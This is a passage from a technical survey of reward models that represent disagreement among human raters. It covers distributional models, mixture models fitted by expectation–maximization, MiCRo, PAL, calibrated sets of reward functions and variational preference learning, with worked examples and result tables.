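Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84 percent of raters put a response above the lower threshold and 16 percent put it above the upper one, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is about 1. If the shares are 69 and 31 percent, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is about 2. A single threshold would give only one equation, which is not enough to solve for both the mean and the standard deviation.

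Each training response has a label, called an anchor, that places it below both thresholds, between them or above both. The model assigns these classes probabilities of 1 − q₁, q₁ − q₂ and q₂. The total loss is the probit loss on vote shares plus 0.1 times a penalty for wrong class predictions. In a simulation where each anchor came from a random draw of the true utility, the method recovered both the means and the standard deviations, but a model trained only on comparisons did not.

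In the experiments on real preference data, the anchors came from models rather than raters. In one version, Fang and colleagues scored every response with Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model. In two others, the language models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded each response on six qualities, and the researchers combined the grades into one score. They set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of these scores.

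The proof requires the share of raters above each threshold, or at least labels that vary from draw to draw as raters' opinions would. Here each response gets one fixed label from one judge, so the learned spread need not reflect disagreement among raters. If a model could predict that label perfectly, the anchor loss would push its probabilities toward 0 or 1, however much people disagreed about the response. The anchors do give the rewards a scale, but that scale comes from the judge's labels.

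The four training datasets were MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, whose "raters" are ten reward models. The table shows the percentage of RewardBench pairs that models based on the 1-billion-parameter Llama ordered correctly.

| Training data | Bradley–Terry | Mean and variance | With Skywork anchors | With DeepSeek-Pro anchors | With DeepSeek-Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
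| MultiPref | 44.7 | 48.1 | 67.0 | 55.6 | 58.6 |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2 | 68.7 | 74.9 | 73.5 | 72.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1 | 65.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3 | 70.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 70.3 |

Without anchors, the mean-and-variance model did worse than Bradley–Terry on three of the four datasets. Anchors improved its accuracy in every case but one, and always made its predicted probabilities more accurate. The gain was largest on MultiPref, where both models without anchors scored below chance. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the best anchored version reached 83.1 percent accuracy on MultiPref, compared with 72.6 percent for Bradley–Terry. The difference on HelpSteer2 was smaller, at 88.8 percent compared with 87.1 percent. On PPE-P, the larger models gained 0.1 to 1.4 points.

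Some of the improvement may come from copying a better judge. Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 93.1 percent on RewardBench, well above any of the trained models. Copying is probably not the whole explanation, because the larger models trained with DeepSeek-Flash anchors reached 83.1 and 87.6 percent, while DeepSeek-Flash itself reached only 81.7. The comparison did not include a Bradley–Terry model trained with the same anchors, which would have helped separate the value of the extra labels from the value of modeling variance.

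### Tests against repeated human ratings

Benchmark accuracy doesn't show whether the predicted spread matches real disagreement. Zhang and colleagues tested this by checking whether distributional models could pick out contested pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Ordinary reward models had done no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5).

The original mean-and-variance model did only slightly better than chance at detection, and its means poorly predicted which response raters preferred. Zhang and colleagues therefore changed its training in two ways.

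First, they used the strength of each preference. In their version, a rater calls a pair a tie if the two rewards differ by at most 0.5, prefers one response slightly if they differ by between 0.5 and 1.5, and prefers it significantly if they differ by more. The model learns to match the share of raters who chose each label. Although the researchers did not present it this way, these cutoffs also solve the scale problem, because multiplying every reward by ten would turn most predicted ties into strong preferences. The strength labels come from the raters themselves, unlike the anchors, which come from AI judges.

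The second change concerns the assumption that the rewards of two responses are independent. Raters tend to give similar rewards to similar responses, so Zhang and colleagues added a correlation ρ to the variance of the difference during training:

σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρσ(A)σ(B).

They estimated ρ from the share of raters who called the pair a tie. They also trained a classifier on HelpSteer2 to predict the distribution of raters' helpfulness scores on the five-point scale.

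| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mean and variance | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Revised mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier on five-point scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The revised model matched the accuracy of ordinary reward models and was better at detecting contested pairs. But its AUROC of 0.615 means it would rank a contested pair above an uncontested one only about six times in ten. That may be enough to select examples for people to review, but it is too weak to identify divisive responses automatically. When Zhang and colleagues used the classifier to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing and 8 were underspecified.

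The classifier's advantage suggests that scores for single responses contain more information about spread than comparisons do. These scores often don't follow a normal distribution. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found that repeated helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2 fell into separate clusters for 28 percent of responses. For 24 percent, some raters gave low scores and others high ones. Each response had only three to five ratings, so some of these gaps will be due to chance.

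A diffusion-based reward model makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. A frozen language model first converts the prompt and response into a vector. Guided by that vector, a small diffusion network starts from random noise and removes it in ten steps, leaving a set of rewards. Each run gives a different result, and the results of 32 runs form the estimated distribution. This avoids the single peak of the normal distribution and the fixed grid of the categorical model, but the small network must run repeatedly for every response. Other models predict a fixed set of quantiles instead.

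Wang and colleagues compared the predicted distributions with the human ratings in HelpSteer2 using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For helpfulness, the diffusion model's distance was 0.80 points on the rating scale, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution of ratings for every response. The diffusion model also had the smaller distance for correctness, but the baseline was slightly better on the two other measures.

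The model also produced distributions with several peaks more often when raters disagreed. For helpfulness, it did so for 63.2 percent of responses that had both low and high ratings, and for 37.6 percent of responses whose ratings all lay within one point of each other. Several peaks are therefore weak evidence that a particular response divides raters.

### Separating camps from low-confidence judgments

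A wide distribution could mean that raters hold strong and opposite views, or that they found the response hard to judge. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two with *PRISM*, an evaluator unrelated to the PRISM dataset. They attach several small scoring heads to a frozen language model, and each head predicts its own mean and standard deviation. Differences between the heads' means are supposed to capture conflicting preferences, and the standard deviations low confidence.

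Training has two stages. In the first, each head k predicts the probability that the chosen response w beats the rejected response l as approximately

σ( (μₖ(w) − μₖ(l)) / √(1 + (π/8)(sₖ(w)² + sₖ(l)²)) ),

where σ is the logistic function and s is the standard deviation. A large s moves the prediction toward one half and reduces how much the comparison changes the head's means. With a gap of 2 between the means, the prediction is 88 percent if both standard deviations are zero but only 66 percent if their squares add up to 20. When a head's means favor the wrong response, training increases its standard deviation. A head can therefore become uncertain about comparisons that contradict it and specialize in the others. The 1 under the square root represents a fixed amount of noise, so this formula, unlike the probit loss, does set a scale.

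In the second stage, the researchers freeze the heads and train a router. The router takes the prompt and any stated criterion for judging the response, and gives each head a weight. The final prediction combines the heads using these weights.

With a 3-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 79.1 percent accuracy on HelpSteer2 and 83.2 percent on RPR, compared with 76.3 and 65.9 percent for a single Bradley–Terry head. Most of the larger gain on RPR probably comes from giving the method the criterion, because RPR is a synthetic dataset designed so that the preferred response reverses when the criterion changes. MiCRo, an earlier mixture model that also received the criterion, reached 78.3 percent on HelpSteer2 and 82.2 percent on RPR.

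On RPR, the heads split into two groups that ranked responses in nearly opposite ways. On HelpSteer2, they mostly agreed. The method can thus find opposing standards when a dataset is built to contain them, but these standards are criteria such as humor and factual accuracy, not the views of different groups of people.

There is less evidence about low confidence. The average standard deviation was 25 percent higher on RewardBench, which the model had not trained on, than on HelpSteer2, which suggests that the standard deviation partly reflects unfamiliar inputs. Zhou and colleagues did not compare it with raters' own confidence or with repeated labels. Since any contradictory label can raise a head's standard deviation, a minority preference that no head has learned could look the same as hesitation. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few public datasets contain the varied judgments needed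 for a fuller test.

### What separate distributions leave out

Even a perfect distribution for every response would not show who disagrees, or whether the people who dislike one response also dislike another. Suppose half of all raters give response A a reward of 2 and the other half give it −2, while half give response B a reward of 1 and the other half give it −3. The raters who like A could be the same ones who like B, or they could be the ones who dislike it.

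| Population | Rewards of group 1 (A, B) | Rewards of group 2 (A, B) | Vote share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same raters like both responses | 2, 1 | −2, −3 | 100% |
| Different raters like each response | 2, −3 | −2, 1 | 50% |

A model that treats the rewards as independent predicts a vote share of 75 percent in either case, because A wins in three of the four combinations of rewards. Both original forms of distributional preference learning make this assumption. The router in Zhou and colleagues' method has a similar problem if its heads stand for groups of people. It also counts combinations in which one head judges A and another judges B, even though a real rater belongs to the same group for both responses.

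The independence assumption can also distort the reward distributions. In the first population, where everyone prefers A, a model that assumes independence can fit the unanimous vote only by shrinking the spreads or widening the gap between the means. For example, some raters might dislike two responses because of their length, while almost everyone agrees on which is better. The model would then miss the disagreement about length.

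Zhang and colleagues' correlation term addresses part of this. If two responses both have a standard deviation of 2 and their means differ by 1, the predicted vote share for the response with the higher mean is 64 percent with no correlation and 87 percent with a correlation of 0.9. But they estimate the correlation from ties, and the estimate can never be negative, so the term cannot represent two responses that appeal to opposite groups. They also use the term only during training, and the finished model still outputs a separate distribution for each response.

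The missing information affects what a developer can do about disagreement. In the first population, half the raters would dislike both responses, so the chatbot would need a third response for them. In the second, offering both responses would give every rater something they like. The distributions for A and B are identical in the two cases, so they can't show the developer which case applies. For the same reason, a developer who sees that 30 percent of raters dislike each of a policy's responses cannot tell whether the same raters dislike every response or different raters dislike different ones.

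## Mixtures of rater types and sets of reward functions

A mixture model keeps track of which opinions go together. Each of its K rater types has a reward function r_k and a weight w_k, the share of raters who belong to that type. If each type follows its own Bradley–Terry model, the predicted vote share is

P(A preferred to B) = Σ_k w_k · σ(r_k(x, A) − r_k(x, B)).

Suppose two rater types are equally common, and one has a reward gap of 3 in favor of A while the other has a gap of 3 in favor of B. The mixture predicts that half the raters pick A 95 percent of the time and the other half pick it 5 percent of the time, so A is picked half the time overall. Averaging the two reward functions first would give the same overall rate, but it would imply that every rater is indifferent.

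In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated two raters who compare cups of coffee by temperature. One likes iced coffee and the other likes it hot, and the data don't record who made each choice. A model that assumed a single rater learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither rater likes. A mixture with two components recovered both tastes. The researchers then simulated one rater who likes short sentences and one who likes long ones. The single-rater model produced many medium-length sentences. The mixture was harder to fit to this language data and failed to separate the two tastes.

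### Expectation–maximization on a small example

If developers knew each rater's type, they could fit each reward function in the usual way. If they knew the reward functions, they could infer each rater's type from that rater's choices. Expectation–maximization (EM) starts with a guess and alternates between the two tasks.

The expectation step estimates the probability q_ik that rater i belongs to type k:

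q_ik = w_k L_ik / Σ_j w_j L_ij.

Here L_ik is the probability that a rater of type k would make all of rater i's choices, which is the product of the Bradley–Terry probabilities of those choices. The maximization step refits each type k's reward function to all the comparisons, weighting rater i's comparisons by q_ik. The new weight of type k is the average of q_ik over the raters.

Suppose four raters each compare five pairs, and each pair contains one long and one short response. Rater 1 picks the long response five times, raters 2 and 3 pick it four times each, and rater 4 picks it once. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each type's reward depends only on length, so the only parameter for each type is how often it picks the long response. The starting guess is that type L picks it 60 percent of the time and type S picks it 40 percent of the time, with equal weights on the two types.

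A type L rater would make rater 1's choices with probability 0.6⁵, or 0.078, and a type S rater would make them with probability 0.4⁵, or 0.010. Rater 1 therefore belongs to type L with probability 0.078/(0.078 + 0.010), or 88 percent. The same calculation gives 77 percent for raters 2 and 3 and 23 percent for rater 4. When each rater's choices are weighted by these probabilities, the long response gets 81 percent of type L's choices and 47 percent of type S's. These two figures replace the starting guess.

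| Round | Rater 1 is type L | Raters 2 and 3 are type L | Rater 4 is type L | Weight of type L | Type L picks long | Type S picks long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 0.50 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 88% | 77% | 23% | 0.66 | 81% | 47% |
| 2 | 97% | 86% | 5% | 0.68 | 86% | 35% |
| 3 | 99% | 94% | 1% | 0.72 | 87% | 27% |
| Final | over 99% | 99% | 1% | 0.75 | 86% | 21% |

The final percentages correspond to a reward gap of 1.9 in favor of long responses for type L and 1.3 in favor of short ones for type S. Because the raters chose the long response 14 times out of 20, a single Bradley–Terry model would predict a 70 percent chance of that choice for every rater, including rater 4.

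The example works because the data link each rater's five choices. Some methods don't use this link, including *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025), which calculates the type probabilities separately for each comparison. In the example, every long choice would then get the same probability of coming from type L. EM would stop after one round with two types that pick the long response 78 and 61 percent of the time. These rates match the overall 70 percent but don't capture rater 4's taste. More varied pairs can help, as the coffee simulation shows, but the conditions under which comparisons can reveal the true types are a separate question.

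With a neural reward model, the maximization step has no exact formula, so developers update the parameters gradually. The expectation step can also be difficult. *Users as Annotators* (2025), which applies EM to a hidden variable for each user, recommends random sampling when the probabilities have no simple formula. An exact round of EM never makes the observed choices less probable, but the procedure can settle on a poor solution, and two types that start identical stay identical. Developers therefore usually try several starting points. EM can also train policies directly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes methods that infer the types while training a policy for each one.

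### MiCRo: weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights are the same for every prompt, although a taste for humor matters more for a birthday poem than for a tax question. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao et al., 2025) replaces each w_k with a weight f_k(x) that a small network, the router, calculates from the prompt. The reward functions are linear scoring heads on a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model. The researchers train the heads and the router together by gradient descent, and an extra loss term favors even weights so that no single head gets most of the weight.

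Their simulated rater types represent scoring criteria instead of groups of people. HelpSteer2 contains separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Shen and colleagues turned the scores for each criterion into preference pairs and pooled about 23,500 of them without recording which criterion each pair came from. They did the same with the nine criteria in the synthetic dataset RPR, which include clarity, creativity and humor.

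The heads specialized in different criteria. One of the ten RPR heads ordered every clarity pair correctly but only 33 percent of the creativity pairs, while another scored 28 percent on clarity and 90 percent on creativity. A single reward model scored 47 percent on clarity and 68 percent on creativity. Choosing the best head for each criterion gave an average accuracy of 92.1 percent on RPR and 81.1 percent on HelpSteer2. These averages are optimistic because the researchers used the test pairs to choose the heads.

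In the second stage, the router also receives a written criterion, such as a request for instructions that are easy to follow. It learns from 50 labeled pairs per criterion. For each pair, the target weight of head k is proportional to

f_k · exp(−loss_k / τ),

where f_k is the router's current weight, loss_k is minus the log of the probability that the head assigned to the observed choice, and τ is a constant that controls the size of the update. With τ = 1, this is the expectation step of EM. Shen and colleagues set τ to 0.001 or less, so nearly all the weight goes to the head that best predicted the choice. They then train the router to produce these weights from the prompt and the criterion.

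The table shows average accuracy across criteria. ARMO is an 8-billion-parameter model trained on more than 500,000 detailed labels.

| Model | HelpSteer2 | RPR | RPR, after training on HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 76.3% | 65.9% | 77.5% |
| Mixture with fixed weights | 76.0% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| MiCRo | 78.3% | 82.2% | 81.3% |
| ARMO | 71.1% | 84.0% | – |

The single reward model did worse on RPR after training on RPR's own contradictory labels than after training on HelpSteer2. MiCRo's 16-point lead on RPR is therefore larger than it would be against a better-trained single model. When both models learned from about 700,000 ordinary preference pairs, its lead was one point (81.1 percent versus 80.0 percent). The fixed-weight results are also doubtful, because the figures for all nine RPR criteria are identical in the two training conditions.

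The heads seem to contain more information than the router uses. Setting the head weights with 16 labeled test examples per criterion raised accuracy to 89.7 percent on RPR and 78.8 percent on HelpSteer2.

Shen and colleagues also prove that if the types differ, a single Bradley–Terry model has some error that training cannot remove. Their proof relies only on the model making the same prediction for every type. The mixture's averaged prediction is also the same for every type, so the same limit applies to it. A mixture can get below this limit only with information about which type applies, such as a written criterion or a rater's earlier choices.

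### PAL: raters as blends of prototypes

A person may like fairly short answers without belonging to a camp that always wants the shortest one. *PAL* represents such a person as a blend of a few prototypes. It builds on the ideal point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced in 1950. Each response is a point in a space, each rater has an ideal point a, and the rater tends to choose the response closer to it:

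P(A preferred to B) = h(‖B − a‖² − ‖A − a‖²),

where h is an increasing function such as the logistic function. A neural network learns the space from the comparisons. Each rater's ideal point is a weighted average of K prototype points that all raters share. If the prototypes for summary length were 50 and 200 words, a rater with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would have an ideal length of 95 words and would usually prefer an 80-word summary to a 150-word one.

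In another version of the method, the prototypes depend on the prompt, and a rater's reward is the weighted average of the prototypes' rewards, computed before the logistic function. A rater with equal weights on "long" and "short" has mild preferences, whereas in a mixture model a 50 percent probability for each type means that the rater's type is still unknown.

Training adjusts the space, the prototypes and the raters' weights together. For a new rater, the developers keep everything else fixed and estimate only the K weights, which takes few comparisons.

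Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested PAL on summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, using simulated raters, a majority of whom prefer longer summaries and a minority shorter ones. An earlier version by Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) used the choices of the dataset's actual workers. It also included Pick-a-Filter, a set of image pairs to which the researchers added color filters that two simulated groups like or dislike.

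| Test | Raters | Without types | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR by length, known raters | Simulated | 58.9% | 92.8% with 2 prototypes |
| TL;DR by length, new raters | Simulated | 55.4% | 91.6% with 2 prototypes |
| Pick-a-Filter | Simulated | 75.4% | 95.2% |
| TL;DR, workers' own choices | Real | 59.3% | 59.7% with 5 prototypes, 59.5% with 10 |

P-DPO, an earlier personalized method, reached 91.0 percent for known raters in the length test but only 55.3 percent for new ones. The comparison on new raters favors PAL because it used ten choices from each of them, while P-DPO used a generic rater.

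PAL is very accurate when researchers build two opposing preferences into the data, but extra prototypes made almost no difference for the real workers who labeled TL;DR. This may be because, as Chen and colleagues point out, those workers followed a strict rubric, and the TL;DR project kept only those who agreed well enough with its own researchers. Disagreement is also rare in the image dataset Pick-a-Pic, where different users agreed on 94 percent of the training pairs that more than one of them labeled. PAL beat the existing reward model PickScore by two points on that dataset, but Chen and colleagues report that it can do so even with one prototype, so rater types don't explain the gain.

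### Choosing the number of types

Developers usually choose K, the number of rater types, by fitting the model with different values of K and comparing how well each version predicts held-out choices. They use held-out choices because a model with more types, if fitted well, always matches the training data at least as well as one with fewer.

A model with too few types merges raters who disagree. A one-type model of the four raters above predicts that each of them picks the long response 70 percent of the time. In MiCRo, one or five heads were too few for RPR's nine criteria, and accuracy was lower.

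Extra types do less harm when data are plentiful. MiCRo's accuracy stayed stable as the number of heads grew, because redundant heads tended to receive low weights. But the router then needed more labeled pairs to distinguish the heads, and Shen and colleagues suggest merging heads whose predictions are highly correlated. Chen and colleagues simulated people with two to six interests and found that PAL's accuracy approached 100 percent as the number of prototypes reached the true number. In another of their simulations, adding prototypes lowered accuracy when each rater had supplied few choices. This is a concern for real datasets, where a rater may have judged only 20 to 40 pairs.

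A mixture can also collapse onto one type during training. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies control tasks in which people watch two short clips of a simulated robot and choose the better one. The model has up to four "experts", each producing its own reward, and a router that weights them according to the robot's movements. Without a penalty for uneven weights, the model collapsed onto one expert within 1,000 passes through the data.

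Yuan and colleagues also varied the size of the rater pool from 10 to 100 people while keeping the number of comparisons constant. With 10 raters, PrefMoE and a similar model with one expert did about equally well on locomotion tasks. As the pool grew, PrefMoE's score barely changed, while the single-expert model's fell sharply. With 100 raters, PrefMoE averaged 84.3 and the single-expert model averaged 77.4, on a scale where 100 corresponds to an expert policy. Adding a second expert raised the average by 4.2 points, and going from two experts to four raised it by another 2.7.

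The result suggests that a more flexible reward model helps more as the pool grows, but it doesn't show that the experts represent different kinds of raters. PrefMoE averages the experts' rewards before applying the logistic function, so each clip still gets a single score, and the router gets no information about the rater. A larger pool may also bring more careless labels. When the researchers flipped an extra 30 percent of the labels at random, PrefMoE kept 88 percent of its original score and the single-expert model kept 74 percent. Some of PrefMoE's advantage with large pools could therefore come from tolerating random errors better.

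### Matching vote shares without types

People don't always fit stable types. Someone may want short answers about cooking and long ones about history. Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, therefore look for a small set of reward functions that together reproduce the vote shares, without asking which rater belongs to which function. Each function r_j has a weight α_j and casts its whole vote for the response it scores higher:

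p̂(x, A, B) = Σ_j α_j · 1[r_j(x, A) > r_j(x, B)].

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If p* is the true vote share for A, the set is ε-pairwise calibrated when

E[(p̂(x, A, B) − p*(x, A, B))²] ≤ ε,

where the average runs over prompts and over pairs of responses from the starting model. For example, if functions with a total weight of 0.7 favor A and 60 percent of raters do, the squared error on that pair is 0.01. The method needs several votes per pair but no rater identifiers.

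A perfectly calibrated set always exists if each rater ranks responses consistently, because the developer could use one reward function per rater. For one prompt with m responses, m(m − 1)/2 + 1 functions are enough, however many raters there are. But Halpern and colleagues prove that no algorithm can find such a set in polynomial time unless P = NP, even with a single prompt and exact vote shares for every pair of responses.

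Calibrated sets are hard to find because not every table of vote shares can come from consistent raters. For example, it is impossible for 90 percent of such raters to prefer A to B, 90 percent to prefer B to C and 90 percent to prefer C to A. Each rater's ranking can agree with at most two of these three preferences, so the shares can add up to at most 200 percent, not 270. A fast method for finding calibrated sets would also quickly test whether a table is possible. Halpern and colleagues show that such a test could solve a known NP-hard problem, ordering the points of a network so that as few arrows as possible point backward.

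A few functions are enough for an approximate match. If k raters are drawn at random and their reward functions are weighted equally, the share of the k functions that favor A on any pair has a mean of p* and a variance of p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The expected squared error over all pairs is therefore at most 1/(4k), so at least one set of k functions must have an error no larger than this. This gives the bound of O(1/ε) functions for a squared error of ε. Twenty-five functions are enough for a squared error of 0.01, a typical miss of 10 percentage points, regardless of the number of raters. The proof shows that such a set exists, but developers can't use it to build one because they don't have the raters' true reward functions to draw from.

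### Removing extreme functions

A set can match the overall votes and still include a function that most people would find objectionable. Halpern and colleagues measure this with a disagreement score, the chance that a function and a randomly chosen rater favor different responses in a random pair. For an ε-calibrated set and any β of at least 2, a function is an outlier if its score exceeds β times the lowest achievable score plus (β + 1)√ε. They prove that outliers have a total weight of at most 1/(β − 1), and that removing them leaves a set with an error of at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))². A developer can remove them using only the set, without new votes.

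The guarantee is strongest when raters mostly agree. With ε = 0.0001 and β = 11, outliers have at most 10 percent of the weight, and removing them leaves an error of at most 0.012. But if the best possible function disagrees with a random rater 5 percent of the time, only functions that disagree more than 67 percent of the time count as outliers.

On very contested data, the definition excludes no function as an outlier. In MultiPref, the majority's average share is 63 percent, so a function that always sides with the majority still has a disagreement score of 37 percent. The outlier threshold is then at least 74 percent, which is higher than the 63 percent score of a function that always opposes the majority.

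### Building the set one function at a time

Because an exact search is impractical, Halpern and colleagues add reward functions one by one:

1. Train a reward model so that σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) is close to the observed vote share, using squared error.
2. Calculate the residual for each pair, which is the observed vote share minus the current set's p̂.
3. Train a new reward model on these residuals, leaving the earlier models unchanged.
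4. Choose new weights for all the models to minimize the squared error, and return to step 2.

Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer A and the first model scores A higher. The first model alone gives p̂ = 1, so the residual is −0.4, and training pushes the second model toward B. If the second model favors B, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the two models match the vote exactly.

The later models correct the set and need not resemble any group's tastes. If 90 percent of raters prefer A, the residual is −0.1. The logistic function can't go below zero, so the loss still pushes the second model toward B, but less strongly.

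Halpern and colleagues built sets of eight reward models, each based on Llama-3-8B, for four datasets.

| Dataset | Pairs | Source of votes | Average votes per pair | Average majority share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | People | 4 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | Reward models | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | People | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | People | 7.6 | 84% |

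On all four datasets, sets of two to four models already had lower error on held-out prompts than the theoretical minimum for a single reward function, and the improvement leveled off at around six models. Part of the remaining error comes from the small number of votes. If a population splits evenly on a pair and only four people vote, even a perfect prediction of 50 percent has an expected squared error of 0.0625.

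### What the single-reward floor measures

The floor assumes a deterministic scorer, which predicts for each pair that all raters prefer the same response. Its error is lowest when it picks the majority's choice, which gives a squared error of (1 − m)² on a pair with majority share m. If 60 percent of raters prefer A, the error is 0.16.

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to vote shares doesn't have this limitation, because it can give the pair a reward gap of 0.41 and predict 60 percent directly, with no error. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that training on vote shares suits the Bradley–Terry model and that the vote share shows how small the reward gap should be. But their comparison treats a single reward as a yes-or-no choice and doesn't include a Bradley–Terry model's predicted probabilities as a baseline.

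The floor is easy to beat when raters are closely split. A predictor that always predicts 50 percent has a squared error of (m − 0.5)², which is lower than the floor by 0.75 − m. At the average majority shares in the table, its error would be 0.12 below the floor on MultiPref and 0.01 below it on HelpSteer2, but 0.01 above it on PersonalLLM and 0.09 above it on TL;DR. Two exactly opposite reward functions with equal weights would make the same predictions, though they contain no information about the raters. The TL;DR result is therefore better evidence for the method than the MultiPref result.

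A set of functions could still predict votes better than one Bradley–Terry model, because a single model can't always reproduce the votes of a mixed population. The experiment doesn't show how large this advantage is.

### One policy or several

Halpern and colleagues reply, without relying on the floor, that a single reward function still produces a single policy. Even if the reward gap correctly represents a 60–40 split, the policy will nearly always produce the majority's choice when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is small. A policy that produces the two responses in a 60–40 ratio picks at random for each prompt, so the same user might get a long answer to one question and a short answer to the next.

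A developer can train a separate policy on each reward function in a set, so that each policy follows one ranking of the responses. The developer could show users answers from several policies, choose the policy that suits a user's stated preference, or pick one at random according to the weights. However, the policies may not correspond to real groups, because many sets of reward functions can produce the same vote shares.

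To find out how different the policies would be, Halpern and colleagues generated 100 responses to each of 50 prompts and ranked them with every reward model in a set. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The correlations between models ranged from −0.33 to 0.69 for MultiPref and from 0.22 to 0.50 for TL;DR. The models clearly differ, but poorly trained models that rank responses erratically could also produce low correlations.

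The highest-ranked responses differed less. On the question of whether the Bible is based on facts, the responses ranked highest by the first five reward models in a set were all cautious and neutral, and differed mainly in length and emphasis. On a question about the most difficult sport, two of the five models ranked the same response highest. These comparisons used responses from the untuned starting model, so they are only indirect evidence of how policies would respond after full training.

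## Reward models conditioned on the individual rater

A set of reward functions can match a population's votes without showing which function suits a particular person. Personalized reward models usually infer this from a few of that person's past choices. Most designs follow one of two approaches. Some compress the choices into a vector, called a latent code, and feed it to the reward model along with the response. Others learn several reward functions shared by all raters and fit a few weights for each person.

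### Turning choices into a latent code

Poddar and colleagues call their method variational preference learning (VPL). It adds an encoder to the reward model, and training adjusts the two together. For language models, it works as follows:

1. A pretrained language model converts each prompt and response into a vector.
2. For each pair the rater has labeled, a small network combines the vectors of the chosen and rejected responses.
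3. An attention layer merges the results for all the pairs into a mean and a standard deviation for every dimension of the code. These define a normal distribution over possible codes.
4. The reward model takes a code z drawn from this distribution, together with the vector for a new response, and outputs a reward r(x, y, z).

For a given code, choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, so the rater prefers A to B with probability σ(r(x, A, z) − r(x, B, z)). The encoder outputs a distribution over codes because a few choices rarely determine what a person wants. In the language experiments, it received up to eight labeled pairs per rater and produced codes with 512 or 1,024 dimensions. The model doesn't need retraining for a new rater, since the encoder can calculate a code from that person's choices. The method doesn't need a name or demographic profile, but the data must record which choices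 came from the same person, which HH-RLHF doesn't do.

Training maximizes

E[log P(observed choices | z)] − β · KL(q(z | rater's pairs) ‖ p(z)),

where q is the encoder's distribution, E averages over codes drawn from it, and p is a prior distribution, usually a standard normal. The first term rewards codes that help predict the rater's choices. The second penalizes distributions that are far from the prior, and β sets the size of the penalty. With β = 1, the objective is a lower bound on the log-probability of the choices, which is too expensive to calculate exactly because it averages over every possible code.

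The penalty has a practical purpose. Without it, the encoder could place each training rater at a separate, isolated point, and the reward model would learn little about the codes in between, where a new rater might land. If one dimension has mean m and standard deviation s, its penalty against a standard normal is

½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²).

A dimension with m = 0 and s = 1 for every rater adds no penalty and carries no information. With m = 2 and s = 0.5, the penalty is about 2.3 before multiplying by β. Using the code is therefore worthwhile only if it improves the predictions by more than the penalty it adds.

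### Putting rewards on a common scale

Poddar and colleagues found that different codes can produce rewards on very different scales. When a rater is perfectly consistent, the loss keeps falling as the gap between two rewards grows, so training doesn't require the reward model to use the same scale for two raters who are equally sure of their preferences.

Differences in reward scale between codes don't affect the order of responses for one rater, but they matter when developers train a single policy to serve every code, because codes with large rewards can dominate the training. They also make it harder to find responses that divide raters, because a reward gap of 5 may mean something different for each person.

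The solution is to replace the raw reward with an average probability of being preferred:

r̃(a, z) = (1/n) Σ_b P(a preferred to b | z),

where the sum runs over n comparison responses. The new reward always lies between 0 and 1. For example, suppose one rater's rewards for three responses are 0, 1 and 2, and another's are 20, 10 and 0. If each response is compared with all three, counting a comparison with itself as one half, the first rater's rewards become 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70. The second rater's become 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17. The range of the second rater's rewards was ten times as large as the first's, and is now less than twice as large.

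This is a Borda count for a single code. A Borda count can misrepresent average utility when it pools people with different tastes, but here every probability comes from one reward function, so the order of the responses doesn't change. Only the spacing between them depends on the choice of comparison responses.

In a simulated maze where users prefer different destinations, policies trained on these rewards succeeded more often than those trained on raw VPL rewards. Dividing each code's rewards by their average worked very badly. All the policies controlled simulated robots or moving points, and the language experiments tested only the reward model's accuracy.

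### Choosing which questions to ask

Some questions reveal more than others about a new rater. Suppose there are two equally common types of rater. Asking the new rater to compare a pair of responses identifies their type with one answer if the two types always disagree on that pair, but gives no information about their type if the two types agree.

To find informative questions, Poddar and colleagues sample many sets of two to eight pairs. For each set, they run the encoder on every possible combination of answers (256 for eight pairs). They keep the set whose answers have the highest mutual information with the code. They do this once, after training, and can then ask every new rater the same questions.

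In the simulated control tasks, policies reached the same performance with half as many questions as when the questions were chosen at random. An appendix describes a larger reduction, from about eight questions to about two. Whether the technique reduces the number of questions as much with language model responses is untested.

### The 2024 results and the 2026 retest

In UltraFeedback-P, each simulated rater judges responses by one criterion. In the two-type version, some raters choose the more helpful response and others choose the more honest one. The four-type version adds one type for instruction-following and one for truthfulness. In 2024, VPL predicted held-out choices more accurately than a Bradley–Terry model on both versions.

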